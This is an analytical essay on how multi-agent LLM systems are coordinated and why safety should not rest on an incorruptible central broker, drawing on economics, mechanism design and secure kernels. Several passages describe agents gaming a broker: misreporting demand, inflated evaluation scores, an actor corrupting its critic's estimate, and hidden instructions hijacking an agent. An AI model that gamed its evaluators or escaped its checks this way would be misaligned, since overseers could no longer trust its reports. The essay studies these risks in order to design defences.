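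The results on errors are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues report an error multiplier for the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It was 4.4 for orchestrated teams, 7.8 for leaderless teams, whose agents all talk to one another, and 17.2 for independent agents. Orchestrated teams also left out needed information less often, in 8.3% of cases, against 11.2% for leaderless teams and roughly 16% to 25% for single agents. But once the researchers accounted for other differences between the arrangements, the error multiplier had no statistically significant relationship with success. Leaderless teams also did better than orchestrated ones at office work, web research and Minecraft, despite their higher multiplier.

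There is some evidence that an orchestrator reduces duplicated work. On a scale from 0 to 1, redundancy averaged 0.41 with an orchestrator, 0.50 in leaderless teams and 0.48 among independent agents. But the paper defines redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, which could be high simply because the agents agreed.

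The orchestrator didn't save the teams any turns. Orchestrated teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, leaderless teams 26.1, and single agents 7.2. Most of these teams had only three or four agents, too few to test Coase's argument well. With three agents, a broker replaces three pairwise negotiations with three links to itself, so it doesn't reduce the number of connections.

Xian and colleagues suggest treating team size as economists treat the size of firms, by comparing the cost of one more agent with what it adds. The best size seems to depend on the task and the model. When Kim and colleagues tried larger teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In tests of building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up a growing share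 of the work. This result measures token use, so it doesn't show that teams of eight built the best applications.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for thinking. On questions that require combining several facts, single agents did as well as the teams or better. This held across three model families, except when the single model had become bad enough at using its context (the text it can take into account at once). An orchestrator may therefore be most useful when a task involves too much material for one model to use well.

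### Faulty workers and lost messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested what happens when one member of a team makes mistakes. They used six existing systems, two for each of three structures, on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation. To cause the mistakes, they either had a language model rewrite an agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors, or used software to alter the agent's messages, by default introducing errors into 20% of the lines or sentences in each one.

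| Structure | Who communicates with whom | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others, which also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All the agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

This is limited evidence for a central coordinator. In the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final answer. The top agent also received several versions of an answer, which Huang and colleagues consider the reason for these systems' resilience. Having several versions might have helped the other structures just as much. The six systems also differed in their roles and number of agents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having an agent in charge from the effect of having more than one answer.

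Checking can also help without a central coordinator. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to correct mistakes. In the more vulnerable chain and flat systems, these measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got nearly the opposite ranking when they disrupted the messages between agents instead of the agents themselves. They ran three team structures more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, with faults that delayed, removed or corrupted messages. Flat teams completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

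Almost all of the difference came from one kind of message, the one that carries results or evidence to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. When that message was lost, the flat teams' success rate was about 66.5 points higher than that of the other structures. When the fault affected an earlier request or observation, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. In the flat teams, the evidence could still arrive by another route, while the hierarchies in this experiment had only one.

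Both experiments fit the idea that teams survive faults when they have a second source of information that the fault doesn't affect. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, that source was another worker's answer, and in Zhou and colleagues' flat teams it was another path for the message. A broker can collect information from several sources, but it can also become the only component that receives it. Better models helped less than the flat structure did. Switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

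About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. For example, a planner might receive a valid file with orders for only 40 of 50 shops and plan the day without the other ten.

A coordinator that notices missing information can request it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes MAS-FIRE, a 2026 study by Jia and colleagues that introduced artificial faults into three team designs. Designs with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that defeated a simple chain. However, feedback doesn't require a central broker, since two workers can check each other.

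### When the coordinator is at fault

Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected records of failed runs and sorted the causes into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their taxonomy covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks, and a language model labelled the failures. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents (such as one ignoring another's input), and inadequate checking of the result.

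*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from forecasting. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, a chain of agents produced a confident probability although the later agents hadn't checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

An orchestrator could in principle prevent many of these failures by giving clear instructions and checking the work, but it can also cause them by doing those jobs badly. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone won't solve the problem, because even capable members can fail in a badly organized team. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs, the most common failures were mistakes that a single agent can make: repeating a step (15.7%), acting against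 the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) and disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%). The taxonomy helps identify what went wrong, but it doesn't compare how often teams succeed with and without a broker.

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the causes of failures in four orchestrated systems, for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. The orchestrator caused most of the failures, and the workers caused only 32.4%. The orchestrators weren't necessarily worse at their jobs, because an orchestrator makes decisions throughout a task and so has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result.

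Zhu and colleagues then studied how certain an orchestrator was about which worker to use next. If it gives worker i a probability of pᵢ, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With seven workers, H is zero when the orchestrator is sure of its choice and about 2.8 when all seven seem equally suitable. They modelled the change in uncertainty over time as

H(t) = A·e^(−γt)·sin(ωt + φ) + β·ln(t + 1) + H₀.

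The first term is an oscillation that fades as the orchestrator makes progress. The second grows as the record of earlier work gets longer, and H₀ is a constant level of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues report that the curve fits the orchestrators' behaviour. They also report that models built for lengthy reasoning often do well on isolated tasks but fail as orchestrators because of the pressure on their context. The formula has six adjustable constants and the runs lasted at most 20 steps, so a good fit is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The warning about context is more convincing, because every worker adds to the record that the orchestrator has to work with.

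Kim and colleagues found that the workers' ability mattered more than the orchestrator's. In their web-research tests, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, for all three model families. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because an orchestrator may cause most failures even though replacing it with a stronger model helps less than improving the workers, particularly if stronger models have the same trouble with long records.

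A simple coordination fault can also stop a whole team. AgentVerse, one of the two hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, starts by having a language model recruit the other agents and list them in a particular format. *MASLab* (2025) ran AgentVerse with a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, and cites this step as a notable source of formatting errors. Such errors accounted for 52.9% of its failures on a general knowledge test and 57.4% on a mathematics test. *MASLab* chose this case because its results were unusually poor, so the percentages aren't typical. But they show that a system can tolerate a bad worker and still depend heavily on a small step that comes before any worker starts.

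Chen and colleagues introduced several faults into a chain of arithmetic problems, including unclear instructions of the kind a careless orchestrator might give, and did 30 runs for each fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered every time from a broken tool because it could do the calculation itself. It reached the right final answer in only 30% of the runs with unclear instructions, and in none of the runs with corrupted context, conflicting outputs or premature actions. Retrying didn't help with those last three faults because each new attempt started with the same bad information. A test on such a simple chain can't show how often these faults occur in real work, but it explains why repeating a step is a poor remedy for a mistake made higher up.

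Orchestrators can also lose correct answers that their workers have found. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Beyond the Strongest*, in which at least one agent had the correct answer to 95.5% of a set of difficult science questions, but the orchestrated team answered only 87.4% correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses that no orchestrator could have recognized. Still, the team's accuracy depended on how well the orchestrator chose between answers as well as on whether the workers found them.

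The orchestrator's mistakes limit how much adding workers can help. If it splits 5% of tasks wrongly and nothing later corrects the mistakes, the team can't succeed on more than 95% of tasks, however many workers it has. A standby orchestrator using the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

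## The case against relying on an incorruptible central broker

When workers compete for resources and credit, a broker has to resist manipulation as well as avoid mistakes, and a designer might hope to build one that nobody can corrupt. The argument against depending on such a broker has four premises:

1. The broker has to judge parts that know more than it does.
2. Whatever the broker rewards, selection favours the parts that produce it, including parts that produce false signals of quality.
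3. Agents can game a simple broker, while a broker clever enough to stop them is an agent that needs a guard.
4. When one broker holds all the authority, one successful attack on it gives the attacker everything.

No single author makes the whole argument. Hayek defended the first premise for national economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has described a version of the second and part of the third for a single learning system. The third also draws on James Madison and the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who wrote about governments and law enforcement. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who wrote about digital contracts, argued for the fourth, as did Peterson, Miller and Duettmann in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017).

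### 1. The parts know more than the broker

Hayek was answering economists who thought that a central board could plan an economy. He agreed that someone with all the facts could work out the best use of resources by logic, but he argued that nobody has all the facts because they are scattered among many people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities. A board could ask for statistics, but statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to the board's decision.

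The wholesaler's broker has the same difficulty. The forecaster may have found that one shop's orders become erratic when a nearby school closes, but the broker receives only a request for 50 units and a figure for its uncertainty. Hayek proposed leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices what he needed to know about conditions elsewhere. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, without needing to know why the price rose.

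In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. By the 1960s, he thought computers had made this easier, because a computer could solve all the supply and demand equations in less than a second. He compared the market to a pre-electronic computing device. He still saw uses for markets, because some problems were too large for any computer and because actual sales had to confirm the computer's forecasts.

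Faster computers don't solve the problem in Hayek's 1945 essay, which is how a planner would get the right numbers to put into the equations. Lange's trial-and-error method comes closer, because the board only has to watch for shortages and surpluses. Suppose the wholesaler's broker sells its 100 units of computing time this way. A fine forecast takes 30 extra units and is worth an extra 45 coins to the forecaster. A thorough plan also takes 30 extra units but is worth only an extra 30 coins to the planner. The broker starts with a price near zero and raises it until the two agents ask for no more than 100 units. At first the forecaster asks for 50 and the planner for 70. When the price passes 1 coin per unit, the thorough plan is no longer worth the price, so the planner asks for only 40 and the broker stops. The forecaster, which values the extra time more, gets it without the broker having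 to learn either agent's value.

However, the forecaster can do better by understating its demand. If it reports its true demand, it pays about 50 coins for its 50 units, and the better forecast is worth only 45. If it asks for 20 units at the start, the price stays near zero and it gets a rough forecast for almost nothing, which leaves it about 5 coins better off. The planner then gets the extra time, and the wholesaler gets the less valuable improvement. Lange's method works when each participant treats the price as fixed, which is reasonable for one buyer among thousands but not for one of two agents.

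Economists disagree about whether advanced AI would weaken the case for local control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that it would, because AI turns local know-how into data that a head office can copy and lets the head office process much more data. For example, they suggest that Walmart's central systems can now learn from sales records what only a local shopkeeper once knew.

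In their model, a head office and N local managers put effort into a joint business, and people put in more effort when they own the assets they work with. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, it is better for them to own the assets. If it can, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, K is the number of managers' assets that the head office can process, and α is the share of the value of extra effort that a manager could get without the head office. With 100 managers and an α of 0.5, a head office that can process 20 assets needs a λ of about 7.6. If AI lets it process all 100, it needs a λ of only about 1.5.

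Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move in the other direction. AI could give a local restaurant owner a franchise head office's expertise in marketing and supply chains, and the owner might then do without the head office. He also doubts that a model of this kind supports sweeping conclusions about planned economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that involve rare situations with little data or can't wait for a distant controller.

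The model assumes that the managers' knowledge reaches the head office without being lost or falsified, which is the more serious gap for a broker. Parson argues in *Max* that even an AI planner with unlimited computing power would do badly if it set production quantities, because the people reporting to it and carrying out its orders would have the same bad incentives as in past planned economies. Lange's approach of setting prices might avoid this problem. *Max* favours a third arrangement, in which markets keep operating and the AI corrects their prices with taxes and subsidies.

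A recent simulation illustrates how hard it is to test central planning fairly. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in artificial economies of 150 industries. The planner did better on a measure of loss that combines unmet demand, inequality, corruption and other harms, averaging 0.10 against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner could use the table of how much each industry needs from the others, while the simulated firms could not, and in one representative economy about 41% of industries had no firm. Giving the planner that table assumes that much of the problem Hayek described is already solved.

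The first premise is probably weaker for software than for economies. Engineers can record everything the forecaster reads and writes, or run it again with different inputs, while a planning board can do neither with a shopkeeper. But if the forecaster is a large neural network, even a complete record of its calculations may not reveal why its forecast is uncertain. Making the broker more capable may not close the gap either, because the parts it has to judge will often be more capable too.

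### 2. Selection rewards false signals

A broker that can't judge the work directly has to reward some sign of quality, such as a test score. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares specifying an AI's reward to writing a contract, which can never cover every case. Agents can profit from the gaps, like Eurisko's name-adding heuristic or, in Demski's example, the parasites in Holland's bucket brigade.

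In those examples, a part exploits the rules, but selection can favour false signals even when no part does anything wrong. Suppose a broker tests 100 agents and gives the job to the one with the highest score. The agents' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1. Each score is the agent's true quality plus some inflation, which is independent of quality. The inflation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s, so some scores are too high and others too low.

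The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a spread of √(1 + s²), and on average quality accounts for a share of 1/(1 + s²) of any score. For the winning agent, this gives

expected quality = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

expected inflation = 2.51 × s² / √(1 + s²).

| Spread of inflation | Winner's average score | True quality | Inflation |
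|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

In the last row, the winner looks outstanding but is less than one standard deviation better than the average agent. No one has bribed the broker, and the agents may not know that their scores are wrong. Choosing from more agents widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality. With 10,000 agents and the same spread of 3, the winner's expected quality rises from 0.8 to 1.2, while its expected inflation rises from 7.1 to 11.0.

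A defender of the broker can argue that inflation makes it less useful but doesn't mislead it. On this view, the broker still made the best available choice, because 0.8 is better than the expected quality of 0 from an agent picked at random. If the broker knows that the spread of inflation is 3, it can also divide each score by ten to get a fair estimate of quality, so it won't pay for a 7.9 when it is getting a 0.8.

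The reply works if the broker knows how unreliable the scores are. Suppose half the agents have scores with an inflation spread of 1 and the other half have a spread of 3. If the broker takes the highest score, the winner will almost always come from the less reliable half, with an expected quality of about 0.7. If it discounts each group's scores separately, the expected quality of its choice rises to about 1.6. But to do this it has to know which agents belong to which group, and the agents with inflated scores have no reason to help it find out.

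If the inflation comes from luck and changes with every test, the broker can average nine tests per agent, which reduces the spread from 3 to 1 and raises the winner's expected quality to 1.8. If it comes from a habit, such as a writing style that the scoring model overrates, all nine tests will contain the same inflation and retesting won't help. The broker then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison of each forecast with the orders that actually arrived. If the broker replaces weak agents with copies of the winner, the copies will inherit this habit along with the winner's modest quality.

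This premise is better supported than the first, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in scores is inflation, and it will be much smaller for brokers that can check results against the world. The example also shows that incorruptibility would not solve the problem, because a broker that perfectly follows the rule "choose the highest score" can still fill the system with agents that are good at getting high scores.

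### 3. Who guards the broker

Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary," and that a government of angels would need no controls. Because people govern other people, he concluded, a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself.

The designer of a broker faces a similar pair of problems. If the broker follows a simple rule, the agents can learn the rule and adapt to it, as the forecaster did when it found that reporting unusual uncertainty got it 50 units. The designer could instead train the broker to detect when such reports are misleading, perhaps by rewarding it for the whole day's results. But a broker that chooses its actions to raise its own score is itself an agent, so someone has to check that the score measures the right thing and that the broker isn't cheating to raise it.

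Hurwicz discussed this regress in his 2007 Nobel lecture, "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?" He had helped found mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to good outcomes, which usually assumes that someone enforces the rules. Hurwicz wanted to treat the enforcers as participants too, with their own interests and opportunities to take bribes. A second guard can watch the first, but the second might also be corrupt. He thought enforcement was still possible, since the chain can end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them. AI designers can't yet count on that, because nobody knows how to build a very capable system that reliably acts on principle.

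### Demski on protected evaluators

Demski asks the related question of whether a single mind can protect the part that evaluates from the parts being evaluated. He starts from the point that learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A learner eventually sees the right answer to a prediction, but when it acts, it doesn't see what would have followed the alternatives.

One common solution, actor-critic learning, uses a predictor to judge actions. The critic estimates how well things will turn out, and the actor chooses what to do. In its simplest form, the credit for an action is

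reward received + critic's estimate afterwards − critic's estimate before.

Suppose the critic expects the day's deliveries to earn 300 coins. The forecaster phones a shop with unpredictable orders, and the critic raises its estimate to 320. The call earns a credit of 20, hours before any van leaves. But if the actor could change the critic's estimate directly, it could raise it from 300 to 1,000 and collect a credit of 700 without phoning anyone. The method therefore seems to require a system for forming beliefs that the actor cannot alter, which Demski calls "incorruptible".

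He finds this unsatisfying, although he describes this part of his argument as conjecture. The critic can't predict everything, so the actor's practical needs should influence what the critic predicts and how much computing time it uses. Either influence could also corrupt the critic. The arrangement also looks more like two agents than one, with one seeking accuracy and the other reward.

Readers of Demski's essay raised several objections. One compared beliefs to a pocket calculator, which is useful without sharing its owner's goals. The same reader thought people get by with partial protection, which makes it hard but not impossible to corrupt one's own beliefs. Another suggestion was to let the critic see the actor's plans, so that it could allow for any attempt to mislead it. A further objection was that some methods learn from rewards alone, without a separate critic. Demski accepted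 that one of these methods might be a counterexample, though such methods tend to need much more experience.

The discussion applies only partly to a broker, because Demski was considering an evaluator and an actor that belong to one mind and learn together. Engineers can run a broker on its own machine and let agents send it only short messages in a fixed format. This makes it much harder for the agents to rewrite the broker, but they can still send it false messages.

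### When a simple broker is enough

The third premise is too strong if it means that agents can game every simple broker. They can't game the rule that splits computing time by the calendar, and even a rule that relies on their reports can make honesty the best policy. In a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the forecaster should bid 45 coins, the full value it places on the extra time. If the planner bids 30, the forecaster wins and pays 30. A higher bid wouldn't change the price, and a bid below 30 would lose.

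However, the auction doesn't prevent the two agents from agreeing to bid low, or the broker from inventing a rival bid of 44. Even honest bids measure what the time is worth to the agents, which may not be what it is worth to the wholesaler.

The regress of guards can also stop early when a decision is easier to check than to make. For example, a few lines of code can confirm that the broker's grants add up to no more than 100 units, and flattery has no effect on that code. The premise is most convincing for decisions that need judgement and are hard to check, such as whether the forecaster or the planner is to blame for a half-empty van. Most credit assignment is of this kind, and it is also where a corrupt broker could do the most lasting harm.

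### 4. One breach can be total

Szabo argued in 2001 that trusted third parties are security holes. A protocol designer can assume in a single sentence that there is a party everyone trusts, but someone then has to build that party, pay for it and protect it. Szabo thought the trusted party was often the most expensive and most vulnerable part of the system.

The early history of Bitcoin fits his view. Peterson and colleagues report that hackers took several hundred million dollars from Bitcoin exchanges, the companies where people trade the currency. People had added these trusted third parties to a system that worked without them, and the exchanges' computers were insecure. The Bitcoin protocol itself, which no single participant controls, held up well.

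Peterson and colleagues make a similar case about AGI, describing one that takes over everything as a benevolent dictator at best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they say that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They argue that if people can give one AGI the right goal, people should use that ability to set up many AGIs that serve different ends and check one another. Their example is the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design the best possible government. They accept that checks and balances make a system slower and less efficient, but consider this worthwhile to avoid the worst outcomes.

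One problem with this argument is that people might be able to set one system's goal but not keep a balance among many systems. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. The framers of the Constitution knew a great deal about human nature and past governments, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AGIs.

Dividing authority can also increase some risks. Suppose a well-protected central broker has a 1% chance of a breach each year. The wholesaler could replace it with ten brokers that each control a tenth of the business, but it couldn't protect them equally well, so each would have a 2% chance a year.

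| Outcome in one year | One broker | Ten brokers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one breach | 1% | 18% |
| Average share of the business lost | 1% | 2% |
| Everything lost, if breaches are independent | 1% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Everything lost, if one flaw opens all ten | 1% | 2% |

The single broker does better in three of the four rows. The ten brokers are better only at avoiding a total loss, and only if the same attack doesn't work on all of them. Ten copies of one language model would probably share many weaknesses.

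Which design is safer therefore depends on how the harm grows with the size of the loss. If losing a tenth of the deliveries costs a tenth as much as losing all of them, the wholesaler should keep the single broker. If a total loss would be permanent, as it might be with an AGI that people could no longer control, accepting many small breaches could be worthwhile to avoid one large one. But if a single part can cause a catastrophe alone, having ten parts creates ten opportunities for one. Goldfarb mentions this risk when he warns that spreading AI's capabilities also spreads dangerous tools.

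A system without a central authority may also be hard to repair. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that no single participant controls. Hackers used a known bug to take about $60 million from it. Ethereum's community reversed the theft by moving to a new version of the system in which it had never happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because the network's appeal was that nobody could override its programs. The ability to undo a theft could also be used to undo a legitimate payment.

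The fourth premise therefore holds for the worst case, but it doesn't show that a central broker is more likely to fail or that it does more damage on average.

### A limit on honest brokers

Even a broker that nobody can corrupt can't always arrange every worthwhile trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a sale between two parties, under these conditions:

- A seller owns one indivisible item, and there is one possible buyer.
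- Each knows privately what the item is worth to them. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so that a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both parties are risk-neutral and care only about the item and money.
- Either can refuse to take part if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

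Under these conditions, if both parties act in their own interest, no rule can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose the planner owns a block of computing time that the forecaster wants. The broker could ask both what the block is worth to them and arrange a sale whenever the forecaster's value is higher. To keep them honest, it could charge the forecaster the planner's stated value and pay the planner the forecaster's. Neither could then gain by lying, because its own statement wouldn't affect its price. But if the forecaster's value is 70 coins and the planner's is 40, the broker collects 40 and pays out 70. The shortfall of 30 coins equals the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that every rule that arranges a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher runs short of money on average.

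The loss can be moderate. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 coins, the best rule that pays for itself allows a sale only when the forecaster's value exceeds the planner's by at least 25. Sales happen 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the missed sales are the least valuable. The average gain is 14.1 coins, or 84% of the 16.7 an all-knowing broker could achieve.

The designer of an AI system can often avoid the theorem by changing its conditions. The broker could own the computing time itself, or the designer could forbid agents to refuse a trade. The designer could also supply the missing coins, although agents might then look for ways to collect coins without doing useful work. The loss also shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Economists later showed that if two parties own equal shares of an item, and their values come from the same distribution,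 a rule that needs no outside money can always give the item to the one who values it more. The theorem therefore matters most for brokers between agents that have different owners and can refuse to trade, such as models from competing vendors.

### Whether such a broker can exist, and whether to depend on one

The four premises don't establish that no incorruptible broker can exist. A calendar rule on a well-protected machine comes close to being one, though it isn't very useful. A more careful claim is that no broker can be both incorruptible and clever enough to manage a general intelligence. The regress of guards makes this plausible, because such a broker would have to exercise judgement that nobody could fully check. This is evidence that such a broker would be hard to build, but far from a proof that one is impossible.

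The other premises support the strong conclusion less. Hayek's argument explains why a broker would make mistakes, but an honest mistake isn't corruption. The argument from concentrated authority describes how bad a breach would be, so it can't show that one must happen. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes the broker is honest.

The weaker conclusion is that designers shouldn't let safety depend on a broker being incorruptible. This follows if they can't be confident in the broker, might not notice its failure in time, and would lose a great deal if it failed. The regress of guards supports the first point. The selection example supports the second, since scores can keep rising when most of the increase is inflation. The argument from concentrated authority supports the third, at least where a total loss would be much worse than several partial ones. The selection example also shows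 that a broker can follow its rule faithfully and still promote the wrong agents, which is a separate reason for the conclusion.

The weaker conclusion doesn't clearly favour an agent society over a broker. Baum's market needed software to run the auctions and stop agents from creating money, and anyone who took over that software would control the market. Peterson and colleagues recognize a similar dependence when they make trustworthy computer security a precondition for their decentralized proposals. Any of these designs can have a component that everything else relies on. The argument gives designers a reason to limit what that component can do and to plan for its failure, but they can still use a central broker to divide computing time.

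## Brokers bound by rules, and brokers split into several

Even a market of agents, such as Baum's, needs a component to run the auction and keep the accounts, so the practical question is how far designers can reduce their need to trust that component.

### An auction house for processor time

*Incentive Engineering* builds on Miller and Drexler's proposal for agoric computing and describes a broker that may be close to the smallest useful one. The broker is an auction house that sells processor time in short slices. Each program submits a bid and gives the auction house access to an account. Before each slice, the auction house compares the bids, runs the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. The auction house needs no information about what a program does or why it needs the time.

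A program with a fixed bid could get stuck, because it has to run to raise its bid but can't run until it wins. Bids therefore rise automatically, at a rate each program sets. If a slice costs 10 coins and a program's bid climbs by 2 coins per slice, starting again from zero after each win, the program gets about a fifth of the processor's time.

Several auction houses can compete, so a program can take its bids elsewhere if one appears to be overcharging. A program can also limit its losses by giving the auction house access only to a separate account that holds a small sum. But it still has to rely on the auction house to report the second-highest bid accurately, because it can't see that bid itself.

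### An auctioneer that invents a bid

Suppose the forecaster bids 100 coins for a block of computing time and the planner bids 60. Under the second-price rule, the forecaster owes 60. An auctioneer that keeps the revenue could claim that the rival bid was 99 and collect 39 coins more. The forecaster couldn't detect the lie, because a rival might well have bid 99.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study auctioneers that cheat only in ways no single bidder could detect. The auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, and each bidder learns only whether it won and what it must pay. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rivals. An auction is credible if the auctioneer earns at least as much on average by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

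Human auctioneers cheat this way. Akbarpour and Li quote one from Connecticut who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. The law also allows Christie's and Sotheby's to call out invented bids, and some online advertising auctions have raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

Their main result is a trilemma. An auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

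- It is static, meaning that each bidder acts once, without seeing what the others have done.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that honest bidding is best whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

The result assumes that the auctioneer wants revenue, that only the winner pays, and that bidders' values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. Each pair of properties then determines one familiar format with a suitable minimum price, though the ascending auction needs some further technical conditions.

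| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed bids | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price sealed bids | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it would detect any extra charge. The disadvantage is that the forecaster has to predict the planner's bid, and its own bid no longer shows what the time is worth to it.

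The ascending auction avoids the problem by hiding the winner's maximum price from the auctioneer. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 coins, the minimum price is 50, and the planner drops out at 60. The auctioneer could pretend that the planner is still bidding and ask the forecaster for 70. The forecaster would pay up to 100, but the bidding has shown only that its value is above 60, so as far as the auctioneer can tell, there is a one-in-four chance that the forecaster will drop out too and leave the block unsold. Given that risk, the lie earns 52.5 coins on average, while an honest sale earns a certain 60.

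Credibility depends on what the auctioneer wants and knows. A broker that has taken a bribe from the planner wants the planner to win, and the theorem doesn't cover that motive. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when only the seller knows its own costs, even the optimal first-price auction is not credible, though an ascending auction can still be. The same problem could arise with a broker that sells computing time if only the broker knows what the machines cost to run.

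The auction house in *Incentive Engineering* uses the only format in the table that isn't credible, for the good reason that sleeping programs can't take part in an ascending auction. One remedy is to publish every bid afterwards, so that the planner would notice a bid of 99 next to its name. But a dishonest auctioneer could show the forecaster one list and the planner another, so this works only if everyone sees the same record.

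### Proving that a small core follows its rules

Even an auction program that follows its rules is exposed to the operating system beneath it, which can overwrite its accounts. Heiser (2025) explains in *The seL4 Microkernel* that the Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code with unrestricted access to the hardware, and probably tens of thousands of bugs. seL4, which Heiser helped develop, is a kernel of about 10,000 lines that does little except keep programs apart and control how they communicate. File storage, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, so an attacker who takes over one of them doesn't gain control of the rest. Heiser's group estimated that a design of this kind would have prevented 29% of the known critical Linux compromises and reduced another 55% to less than critical.

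seL4 controls access with capabilities, which work like keys. Each capability identifies one object and specifies what its holder may do with it. The planner might have one key for reading the forecast and another for writing routes. Without a key to the ledger, it couldn't change the accounts even if a shopkeeper's hidden instruction took it over completely. On Linux or Windows, a program normally gets all the permissions of the user who runs it. A key can also lead to a checking program instead of the object itself, so the ledger could sit behind a program that rejects any entry that would create coins.

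Capabilities also protect against the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own permissions. Brokers are particularly prone to this. For example, an agent might ask the broker to save a report under the ledger's file name. A broker with general permission to write files could then overwrite the ledger. With capabilities, the agent has to supply a key to the file, and it has no key to the ledger.

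In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code can only do what a formal specification allows. For some versions of the kernel, later proofs extend this to the machine code that the processor runs. They also show that in a correctly configured system, no program can read or change data without permission, or stop another program from using its resources.

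The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. This is the project's own claim, but it is more convincing because the foundation also reports defects in unverified code, such as the boot code.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The hardware must work correctly, including devices that write directly to memory, and so must about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code. The proofs also leave out timing, so two programs that should be isolated might still signal to each other by varying how long their operations take.

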